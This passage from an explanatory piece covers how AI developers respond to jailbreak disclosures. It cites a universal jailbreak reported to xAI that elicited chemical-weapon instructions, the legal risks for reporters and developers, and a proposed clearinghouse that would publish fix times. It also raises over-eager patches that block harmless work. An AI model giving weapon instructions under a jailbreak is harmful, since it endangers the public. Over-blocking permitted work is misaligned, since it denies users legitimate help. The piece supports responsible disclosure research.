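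Some reports get no useful answer. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. One case doesn't show how xAI handles reports in general, and Barton-Cooper can't see whether anyone acted on the report. Someone could measure developers' responses better by sending them all comparable reports and recording when each replied and when the jailbreak stopped working.

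Developers may stay silent partly because they fear lawsuits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a written record of a known risk could later help someone prove the developer was negligent. Researchers face legal risks too, because testing for harmful answers can break a company's terms of use, and the usual protections for security researchers may not cover jailbreaks.

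Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would rate reports, warn all affected developers at once, pay researchers and publish how long each company took to fix a jailbreak. University researchers took a first step in July with FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports to CERT/CC, though developers can still choose not to respond. Gleave's organisation tests models for developers and might benefit from such a system, but coordinated reporting has worked for software flaws since 1988.

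Publishing repair times could, however, encourage developers to rush out patches that block a lot of harmless work. The clearinghouse could discourage this by publishing, next to each repair time, how many false positives the patch added, and by accepting reports from people the patch has wrongly blocked.
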